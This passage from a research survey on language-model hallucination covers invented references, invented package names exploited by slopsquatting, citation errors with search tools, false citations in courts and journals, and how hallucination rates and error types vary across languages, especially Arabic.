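Every numerical part of a reference was wrong more often than any name or title. This is partly because Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real only if its authors and title closely matched an existing work, so references with badly wrong authors or titles were left out of the table. But a wrong journal didn't disqualify a reference, and GPT-4o got the journal wrong half as often as the volume. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was less reliable on numbers than on names, at least within references.

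GPT-4o also supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented works. Checking only that the DOI worked would have missed nearly two-thirds of these, because 21 of the DOIs belonged to unrelated articles. Invented works made up 6% of the references on major depression, a heavily studied disorder, but 29% of those on binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder. That fits the general pattern of more errors on less familiar subjects.

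### Package names

Programmers install packages (ready-made code) by typing their names. When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it, a tactic called slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026. The models named packages roughly 144,000 times, and 6,363 of those names were invented. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The prompts came from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer test, had a rate of 4.8%. The best models have therefore hardly improved, but this open model now does about as well as the commercial ones.

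Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct names as invented. The check in *HALOGEN* made the same error with "win32com".

All five models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of these were one character away from the name of a real package. A person would probably recognise such a name as a slip, but a computer looks for exactly what the programmer typed. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names, and 25 of them became real packages within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware.

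Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the package names their detector flagged were already in Python's public registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Checking only that a package exists would not catch these names.

### Search tools and web addresses

Language models often get part of a reference wrong even when they can search the web for identifiers instead of recalling them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the full references of 931 papers, with search switched on. Only 50.9% of the references were completely correct.

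Most of the faults were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details they should have given and invented 1.8%. The issue number had the lowest score, 72.0%, mainly because the models left it out in 24.9% of cases. They got it wrong in only about 3%. They named the author correctly in 91.1% of cases, partly because the prompt named the first author and the scoring checked only that surname. When the researchers required every author's surname, accuracy fell to 79.6%.

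Search also worked less well for new papers. These are the percentages of correct details for highly cited papers and for papers from 2025 and 2026:

| Detail | Highly cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 41.4% |

The models searched for nearly all of the recent papers, so much of their accuracy on famous ones evidently still came from memory. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their answers against records from a reference database, the share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

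Web addresses can be false even when a model has just searched the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems. It counted a link as invented if the link didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. Those reports averaged 113 links each, of which about 15 were invented.

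A real page that nobody archived would also count as invented, so some of these rates may be too high. In a second test, on three newer models, the share of links that didn't work ranged from 4.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 9.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), including links to real pages that had since disappeared. When the researchers gave the same models a tool for checking links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers didn't work. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

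*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Search makes some invented identifiers easy to remove, but a reader also has to check what the source contains, because a working link or a real case may not support the claim beside it.

### Court filings and published papers

False citations often get passed on to other people. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. They include orders written by judges themselves. Law360's *2 Attys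 Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited authorities an AI had made up.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million academic papers. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because of gaps in the databases or formatting problems, so they counted only the increase since then as hallucinated. By August 2025, this increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences. They estimate that papers from 2025 in four collections contain about 147,000 hallucinated references.

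Maxim Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million from PubMed Central in an audit published in *The Lancet*, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. One likely reason is that, as *Practical Neurology* notes, Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented article may well lack. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because it would also include any increase in hard-to-match references from other causes.

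Neither study proves that a chatbot wrote a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate fraud as another possible cause, and Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy a false reference from a database or reference manager. But the timing is consistent with chatbots being a cause, and Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in fields where more of the writing appeared to come from AI. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and they suggest this may be because chatbots had gained search and research functions by then. These functions could have increased the number of false references in papers by encouraging more authors to use chatbots.

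In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The published record would be slow to show such a change because papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission. The *Lancet* audit ended in February 2026. Corrections are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

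### What incident records leave out

A list of court cases doesn't count the correct citations, so it can't show how often a tool invents them. The same 2,203 cases could come from a tool that invents one citation in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on how many lawyers use it and how many check its output. An increase in cases could mean more errors, more use or more vigilant judges. Some cases are also recorded late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the October total leaves 939 from earlier years. If the tracker is Charlotin's, it has added more than 200 of those since the end of 2025.

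Charlotin's database covers only cases in which a court addressed the hallucination. The full number of false citations is necessarily larger, according to the database's description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database lists the AI tool for some entries only as "implied", so it may also include a few errors that people made without AI.

The records over-represent errors that are easy to prove, just as a detector that works best on names makes names look more error-prone than they are. A court can look up a case number in minutes, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check. Showing that a real case doesn't support an argument takes longer. When Liu and colleagues inserted errors into citations as a test, a GPT-5 system with search tools caught only 52.8% of those that gave the right case but the wrong page. Its overall scores imply that more than half of its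 warnings were false alarms.

Errors in explanations are even less likely to enter such records. In one AuthenHallu conversation, a user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains when lifted to that height. The model gave the same formula for both but concluded that the energies were different. The reply contains no false name, number or citation that anyone could look up.

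## Hallucination rates across languages

Most of the evidence concerns English, and studies of other languages disagree about whether models hallucinate more in smaller languages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates for 30 languages and found no link with how much text a language has online. Three other studies found more errors in at least some of the smaller languages. The studies gave models different tasks and checked the answers in different ways, so part of the disagreement comes from how they measured errors.

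### A detector for 30 languages

For the 30-language study, GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions about 25,685 Wikipedia articles, each question in the language of its article. Eleven open models with at most 9 billion parameters, from six families (Llama 3, Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), answered at length without seeing the articles. A detector then compared each answer with the article and marked every token as hallucinated or not.

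To train the detector, the researchers took about 30,000 of Mishra and colleagues' English passages with inserted errors and translated them automatically into all 30 languages. They measured the detector's accuracy on answers in which GPT-4 had inserted errors. People also marked the errors in the Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish answers.

The detector misses some errors and raises false alarms, so ul Islam and colleagues correct its count:

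hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

If the models write 100,000 tokens in Hebrew and the detector flags 6,700, about 5,540 of the flagged tokens should be real errors, because the detector's precision in Hebrew was 82.75%. Its recall was only 32.97%, so those 5,540 are about a third of all the errors, which gives an estimated total of 16,800, or 16.8% of the tokens.

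Of the 30 languages, Hebrew has the highest published estimate of the hallucination rate, at 16.81%. Sindhi has the lowest, at 5.83%, although it has only 18,000 Wikipedia articles. The detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. Most of the nearly threefold difference between the estimates therefore comes from the correction for the detector's errors, which multiplies the Hebrew count by 2.5.

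Across the 30 languages, hallucination rates didn't correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, or with the size of its Wikipedia. Each model's average rate across languages was between 7% and 12%. Small models hallucinated more than large ones. Models that officially support more languages hallucinated more than those that support fewer, though that result comes from only a few model families.

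### Limits of the correction

The formula assumes that precision is the same in the test answers as in ordinary ones. But precision depends on how common errors are. In an invented example, a detector catches 75% of wrong tokens and falsely flags 3% of correct ones. Researchers measure its precision (91.5%) on test answers in which 30% of the tokens are wrong, then apply it to answers with fewer errors:

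| True rate | Tokens flagged per 1,000 | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 246 | 30.0% |
| 15% | 138 | 16.8% |
| 5% | 66 | 8.0% |

Two languages with true rates of 5% and 15% would appear to differ by a factor of two instead of three. An effect like this would make a link between hallucination rates and language size harder to detect. The formula described earlier, which uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision, gives the right answer in all three rows.

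The accuracy figures for 25 of the languages also depend entirely on errors that GPT-4 inserted. To justify this, ul Islam and colleagues compared estimates based on GPT-4's errors with estimates based on human labels in the five languages that had both, and found a strong correlation (0.83). However, both sets of estimates start from the same number of flagged tokens, so they would tend to correlate anyway. Using the human labels lowers the German estimates by about a quarter and raises the Arabic ones by about a tenth. All five are high-resource languages, so the comparison provides little evidence about lower-resource languages such as Sindhi.

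The researchers had to drop some low-resource languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. If models also make the most factual errors in those languages, leaving them out would hide part of the difference in error rates between languages. The 30 languages that remain don't include English.

The questions also differ between languages because each set comes from that language's own Wikipedia. If Sindhi articles of the required length are mostly about well-known subjects, the Sindhi questions would be easier than the Hebrew ones.

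### Studies that found gaps

An earlier study kept the subjects the same. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, asked models for biographies of people who led their countries in 2015, in nine languages. They translated the answers into English and scored them by Min and colleagues' method. The table gives the percentage of atomic facts that English Wikipedia supported:

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
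|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 62% | 70% |
| Spanish | 57% | 63% | 70% |
| German | 57% | 63% | 66% |
| French | 59% | 61% | 64% |
| Swahili | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| Chinese | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Arabic | 24% | 53% | 45% |
| Korean | 18% | 48% | 45% |
| Bengali | 12% | 58% | 36% |

The amount of training text doesn't explain this ranking. Swahili has far less text online than Chinese, but all three models were much more accurate in Swahili. The top five languages all use the Latin alphabet, and none of the bottom four do. The gap between languages also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 was almost five times as accurate in English as in Bengali, while for GPT-4 Turbo the difference was four percentage points.

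Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, used a similar method for 19 languages and six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23 families. They chose 485 people who had a Wikipedia page in every one of the languages, and tried three set-ups:

| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, local Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
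| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

In every column, accuracy is lower for languages with fewer resources. The three set-ups are nearly the same test for English, so the differences of one to three points in that row roughly indicate the noise. Accuracy drops by at least 17 points from English to the low-resource group. That group includes Javanese and Malay. When tested in these two, the models rarely answered in the right language, and the researchers discarded answers in the wrong language, so few answers remain for them.

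The newest of the three studies gives models the source text. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, asked questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia article that the model could read. They trained small detectors on false answers by GPT-5-mini, then counted the answers in which the detector flagged at least one token:

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
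|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The smallest model had trouble with both Danish and Icelandic. The 70-billion-parameter model did almost as well in Danish as in German, but the detector still flagged about one in five of its Icelandic answers. The counts cover faithfulness errors, and Thoresen and Smart did not correct them for the detector's mistakes.

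### Reading a text and recalling facts

The difference in task does not seem to explain the disagreement. Models had to recall facts in the 30-language study and only had to read in the Icelandic test, but the biography studies also relied on recall and still found gaps.

Giving a model the relevant text removes most errors in widely used languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on facts that it could state in one language. The model answered correctly in 62.3% of cases when asked across 12 languages, and in 96.0% when also given the relevant article. It evidently understood the questions, and most of its failures were in recall.

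A model that reads a language poorly can make mistakes even when the text it is given contains the answer. The very high Icelandic hallucination rate for Qwen3-0.6B may mostly reflect how little Icelandic such a small model has learned. A reading test can therefore show a large gap between languages that is not caused by missing facts.

### Answer length

Models tend to write less in smaller languages. When prompted in English, the models that Chataigner and colleagues tested gave an average of 79 facts per biography in English and 38 in the low-resource languages. Shafayat and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave fewer facts in Bengali than in English, though it was nearly as accurate.

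A short answer can look more accurate than a long one if the model leaves out the details it is most likely to get wrong. For example, a model might write "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist who won two Nobel Prizes" in one language and add the year she moved to Paris in another. Only the second answer risks a wrong date. Differences in length could therefore hide a gap in accuracy between languages, but they can't easily explain the gap between English and the low-resource languages, because answers in the low-resource languages were both shorter and less accurate.

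Chataigner and colleagues reduced the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, so an answer with five facts, all correct, would score less than 40%. This penalty may explain some of the apparent inaccuracy in small languages, although the average answer had well over ten facts.

In the 30-language study, longer answers contained more wrong tokens in total, but length had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the share of tokens that were wrong. Dividing by length avoids penalizing a model for writing longer answers, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users will find in an answer or how much useful information they will get.

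### How tokenizers split words

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers learn mainly from text in high-resource languages, so they cut unfamiliar words into more pieces. Thoresen and Smart warn that this could inflate the hallucination rates for small languages.

The effect is clearest when researchers count answers with at least one flagged token. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens at random, it will flag about 5% of correct five-token answers and 14% of correct 15-token answers. An Icelandic answer that is split into more tokens than an English answer with the same meaning could therefore be more likely to get a false flag.

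A per-token rate is safer than a count of wrong tokens, because extra tokens also increase the total. Splitting raises the rate only if the tokenizer splits wrong words more finely than correct ones. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains one wrong name. If the name takes two tokens and every other word takes one, 18% of the tokens are wrong. If the name takes six and the others take two each, 25% are wrong. Tokenizers split rare names into more tokens than most words, so this could matter for errors in names. Cogito 70B's per-token rate was 15% in Icelandic and 2% in English, a ratio too large for splitting alone to explain easily.

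Tokenization could also cause errors, not just change the count. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found lower accuracy in languages with less efficient tokenization. But they compared only five languages, and the ones with inefficient tokenization also have less training text and don't use the Latin alphabet, so the comparison can't separate these three possible causes.

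### Weak detectors

Datta and colleagues tested whether detectors also get worse in smaller languages. They translated simple factual questions into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and trained detectors on the internal activity of four open models. The table shows the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 questions about capitals. The last column is for a related detector that they trained only on English.

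| Language | Correct answers | Detector AUROC | AUROC with English training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| German | 74% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | 44% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 37% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Urdu | 31% | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Llama's accuracy fell by more than half in Bengali and Urdu, but the detector got only somewhat worse when trained on examples in the same language. When trained only on English, it was hardly better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all the languages together worked about as well as training on each one separately. Ul Islam and colleagues also trained their detector on all their languages together, but its very low recall for Hebrew shows that joint training isn't always enough. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which also uses a model's internal activity, reports that detection was nearly as good in French as in English but worst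 in Amharic, where the models recall few facts.

Thoresen and Smart report that the detector was about 90% accurate in both Danish and German on their reading test. A difference in detector quality therefore can't explain why the detector flagged something in 52% of Qwen3-0.6B's Danish answers but only 17% of its German ones. Thoresen and Smart give no accuracy figure for Icelandic, so some of the Icelandic flags could be false alarms.

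Datta and colleagues measured the drop in Llama's accuracy by comparing its answers with known ones, so the result doesn't depend on a detector. Their translations were about 90% correct, and the results of their answer-matching program agreed with human judgments in more than 88% of cases outside English. Translation and matching errors could explain part of the fall from 86% to 31%, but not all of it. When asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, the model correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German, but it answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali.

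### Thin reference articles

Wikipedia is missing more facts in small languages. Shafayat and colleagues compared the longest biographies in several Wikipedias with the English articles on the same people. Translated into English, the Swahili articles averaged 866 words, while the English articles averaged 5,003. When the researchers checked the same generated biographies against both sets of articles, the scores based on the shorter articles were less reliable.

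Results from Chataigner and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. For medium-resource languages, switching from English to local Wikipedia lowered the score from 61.3% to 47.8%, although the prompts stayed the same. Not all of the drop comes from missing facts, because after the switch a small model, Mistral 7B, also had to check facts in languages it handled less well.

Using English Wikipedia for everything avoids thin articles but introduces another bias. A local politician may have no English article, while a person with pages in 19 languages is probably well covered in English. The study also included more Americans than people of any other nationality. Its results may therefore understate how often models make errors about people known mainly in one country.

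Translating the answers into English could also introduce mistakes. To check, Shafayat and colleagues translated biographies with known scores into the eight other languages and ran them through the whole process. On average, the scores were off by no more than four percentage points. An error of that size is too small to explain GPT-4's 13-point gap between English and Chinese.

Unreliable references and detectors therefore make some of the published gaps too large, but a gap remains when researchers use the same people and the same English articles for every language. The 30-language study doesn't rule out this gap, because its questions differed between languages.

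### The same fact in several languages

Asking for the same fact in several languages is a more direct way to study the effect of language. For their tiers of languages, Shen and colleagues instead used different facts with English labels.

*ECLeKTic* uses articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias. German Wikipedia, for example, has a page on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt, but the other 11 don't. Gemini generated questions from such articles, and people checked the questions and their translations. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages. The second column below is calculated from the two scores the paper reports.

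| Model | Correct in the original language | Share of those also correct across the 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% |

Averaged across languages, even the best models lost about a third of the facts they could state in the original language. The averages seem to include the original language itself, where the score is always 100%, so the loss in the other 11 would be slightly larger. Qwen 2.5 models with more than 14 billion parameters knew more facts than smaller ones but were only about seven percentage points better at carrying them over to other languages.

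The scores don't separate false answers from replies such as "I don't know", so they measure lost knowledge rather than hallucination. They also depend on the assumption that a fact is rare in a language's training text if that language's Wikipedia has no article on it. If the fact is common there, the model may have learned it separately in each language.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 62.3% to 70.0% when Goldman and colleagues gave it the language the fact came from, and to 75.8% when they gave it the title of the original article. The model had therefore stored some of the facts it failed to produce without these hints.

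Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, used about 800 easier questions, such as which country Mumbai is in. They covered 13 countries and asked every question in 13 languages, one for each country. Several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. The table compares the error rates for questions in the language of the country concerned with those for questions in other languages:

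| Model | Wrong in the country's language | Wrong in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0% | 45.8% |

These gaps probably overstate how much knowledge the models lose between languages, because the language of the question is a clue to the answer. A model that knew nothing about Al Shashai could guess "Saudi Arabia" just because the question was in Arabic. If it always guessed this way, it would make no errors in the first column and get every question wrong in the second. The questions in *ECLeKTic* are less open to this problem because few of their answers are likely to be as predictable as the name of a country.

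### Names in another script

Both studies found that facts carry over more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro did as well in Indonesian as in the European languages, which are unrelated to Indonesian but share its Latin alphabet. Aggarwal and colleagues found relatively few errors in Swahili and Turkish, which also use the Latin alphabet. The high scores for Swahili biographies fit this pattern.

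Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested the idea on five newer open models that reason before answering, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. They used *ECLeKTic* and a similar question set in 31 languages. After controlling for each model's ability, the difficulty of the questions and how well the model read each language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the original language. A shared language family made no significant further difference, and neither did asking in the original language itself.

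This is a correlation, and questions may also be harder to translate well into another script. So the researchers ran an experiment, starting each model's reasoning either with an opening that included the key name in its original spelling or with the same opening without the name.

| Model | Different script, without name | Different script, with name | Same script, without name | Same script, with name |
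|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

The original spelling helped mostly when the scripts differed, so some errors came from unrecognised names. But it closed only 13% to 38% of the gap between the two kinds of question. Training two models to reason about possible spellings also brought modest gains.

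A model can misread a name and make an error that looks like a gap in its factual knowledge. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B in Hindi which country Dijon is in, it misread the name as "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil. It correctly answered France when asked in English.

### Removing facts from the training text

A model that gives the same fact in two languages may have transferred it from one to the other or learned it separately in each. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models often store such facts twice. To distinguish the two possibilities, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model trained on English text and trained it further on Persian. For one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts.

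The test asked the model to choose the right answer from five similar ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table covers only facts that the model got right in English:

| Persian training text | Also correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All sentences about the subjects removed | 39.9% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
| A similar amount of other text removed | 61.6% |

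The model carried some facts over from English, but much of its knowledge in Persian came from Persian text. The last row rules out the smaller amount of text as the cause of the drop. The middle row suggests that a model can learn a fact that no single sentence states, perhaps from neighbouring sentences.

Facts about rare names hardly carried over from English to Persian. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, the model scored close to the version without any Persian training, while on those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions it scored 46% to 51%. It scored lower on facts about Persian subjects (25.0%) than on facts about globally known ones (41.5%), though the 25.0% is uncertain because the model knew only about 24 of the Persian facts in English. The typical Persian subject had 284 mentions in the English text, while the typical global one had 196,000.

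The model had only 572 million parameters, so it is a poor guide to how much a current commercial model would carry over from one language to another. The results do suggest that a person who is well known in one country can be obscure to a model when the question is in another language. This extends the once-seen-fact argument, which counts how often a fact appears in the whole training text. If models carry little over between languages, a fact that appears many times in Persian could still be effectively rare for a question in English.

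A lack of text in the right language only partly explains such errors. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) describes methods that have a model search its memory through other languages before it answers. These methods recovered facts from *ECLeKTic* that the model had missed in the language of the question. They also helped on a second test, where Wikipedia covers every fact in all the languages tested. In those cases, the training text in the user's language probably included the fact, but the model still needed another language to recall it.

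## Which details go wrong in languages other than English

A model can have the same error rate in two languages but make different kinds of errors, such as mostly wrong dates in one and garbled sentences in the other. To compare them, researchers have to sort the errors that models make naturally in each language by type. The most detailed work of this kind is on Arabic, and there are less direct studies of Chinese and Japanese. Wrong names and dates are common in all three languages, as they are in English. However, most published figures are shares of errors or depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

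### Arabic answers marked by experts

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked Fanar-1-9B, an open model built for Arabic, 4,000 questions. Experts wrote 1,000 questions on each of four subjects (Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography) and checked every claim in the answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if a supporting date or quotation was wrong, even if its main point was right. The experts found errors in 1,789 answers (44.7%) and marked 2,419 incorrect spans of text.

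One question was which chapter of the Qur'an has two verses at which readers prostrate themselves. Fanar correctly named Surah al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29, when the second is 77. The experts marked only "29" as wrong, but the median marked span was six words long, and only 8.1% of spans were a single word.

The experts sorted the spans into five broad types:

| Broad type | What it covers | Share of spans |
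|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | A wrong name, date, number, place, role, event, cause or definition | 58.9% |
| Context inconsistency | An unsupported claim, a wrong citation or source, or more detail than the evidence allows | 27.4% |
| Factual fabrication | An invented entity, source, event or explanation | 11.1% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant response | No usable answer | 1.5% |
| Logical inconsistency | A faulty inference, self-contradiction or false denial | 1.1% |

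The 58.9% includes wrong causes and definitions as well as wrong names, dates and numbers. Bekhouche and colleagues define 22 narrower types, with separate ones for entities, dates, numbers and places, but they give shares only for the broad types, so their analysis doesn't show whether Fanar made more mistakes in dates than in names.

Other researchers could count these errors themselves, since the released data include the text of each span and a written explanation of the mistake. An earlier version with 2,400 questions, *HalluTruthQA* (2026), also labels broad and narrow error types. Using software to do the counting would be risky. When four open models were tested on the earlier version, the best score for detecting whether an answer contained an error was 0.880 out of 1, but the best score for locating the error was only 0.516. A competition based on the larger dataset, *Halluscoring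 2026* (2026), asked entrants to detect hallucinated answers and choose the right option, but not to classify the errors.

### Why Islamic questions differ

The mix of errors changed greatly with the subject:

| Subject | Answers with an error | Error spans | Share of spans that were contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 46.4% | 528 | 92.6% |
| History | 35.3% | 399 | 79.8% |
| Geography | 47.5% | 806 | 59.1% |
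| Islamic knowledge | 49.7% | 686 | about 21% |

(The 21% is calculated from the other figures and the overall 58.9%.) In answers about Islam, 60.9% of the spans were context inconsistencies, compared with about 14% in the other three subjects combined. One likely reason is that religious questions often call for evidence as well as an answer. For example, one question was which verses of the Qur'an mention shipbuilding and which prophet practised it. Fanar named Moses instead of Noah and cited the wrong verses.

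The experts classed that mistake as a wrong source attribution, which is a context inconsistency. But it consists of a wrong name and wrong numbers, and they classed a similar mistake, the "29" in the answer about Surah al-Hajj, as a numeric error and therefore a contradiction. Such choices may explain part of the difference between religion and the other subjects. The narrow error types don't always match the words that are wrong, either. When asked which city was the Capital of Arab Culture for 2024, Fanar named Setif in Algeria instead of Tripoli in Lebanon. This is listed as a date error, apparently because Setif held the title in 2007.

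Fanar's wrong verse numbers resemble the wrong volume and page numbers that GPT-4o often gave for real articles. The answers to the religious questions may therefore contain many errors of a kind that also occurs in English.

If the dataset had left out Islam, contradictions would make up about 74% of the errors instead of 58.9%. In geography, 28.7% of the spans were fabrications, compared with about 2% in the other subjects. A comparison of Arabic with English would therefore need questions on the same subjects, because a difference in subject could otherwise look like a difference in language.

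The type labels seem fairly consistent. Two reviewers checked the experts' work and closely agreed with them on both the broad types (kappa of 0.86) and the narrow ones (0.80). But the reviewers were checking records that already had labels, which probably produces more agreement than labelling the same answers from scratch.

### Longer questions

Fanar made more errors on long questions:

| Length of question | Questions | Answers with an error |
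|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 948 | 42.5% |
| 6–10 words | 1,929 | 39.0% |
| 11–20 words | 935 | 52.2% |
| More than 20 words | 188 | 77.7% |

Bekhouche and colleagues point out that long questions may contain more names, conditions and requests, and they don't treat length as a cause. The number of requests alone could explain the rise. If a model had a 40% chance of getting each detail wrong, independently of the others, it would make at least one error on 64% of the questions that ask for two details and 78% of those that ask for three, and the second figure is almost exactly the rate for the longest questions.

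Long answers also contained errors more often than very short ones, but the rate didn't rise steadily with length. Errors appeared in 20.2% of answers of up to five words, 59.3% of those of 16 to 30 words and 56.1% of those of more than 60.

### Wrong names and wrong values in Arabic

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, counted errors in names and values separately. A value error is a wrong date, age or similar figure. They put 300 Arabic questions to 12 models and had the same models summarise 100 news articles. Two native speakers labelled each output, and a third person settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each kind of error for six of the models:

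| Model | Wrong name, answers | Wrong value, answers | Wrong name, summaries | Wrong value, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 6.7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0% | 12.7% | 3% | 4% |
| Allam 7B | 8.3% | 24.0% | 3% | 6% |
| Fanar 9B | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27% | 25% |
| Jais 6.7B | 13.7% | 10.3% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 19.3% | 29.7% | 24% | 20% |

When answering questions, 11 of the 12 models made more value errors than name errors. The exception was Jais, which may have given fewer exact figures to get wrong because more than half of its answers were too general or imprecise. Fanar also wrote the answers in HalluTruthQA-4K. That dataset has no counts of names and numbers, so Fanar's results here are the nearest substitute.

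The order is the same as in English, where numbers had the highest error rate in ChatGPT's biographies and GPT-4o did slightly worse on dates than on people. But these percentages are shares of all answers, including those with no value or no name. For GPT-4o, they amount to 20 answers with a wrong value and 12 with a wrong name. If 100 of the 300 questions called for a value and 60 for a name, GPT-4o would have been equally reliable on both.

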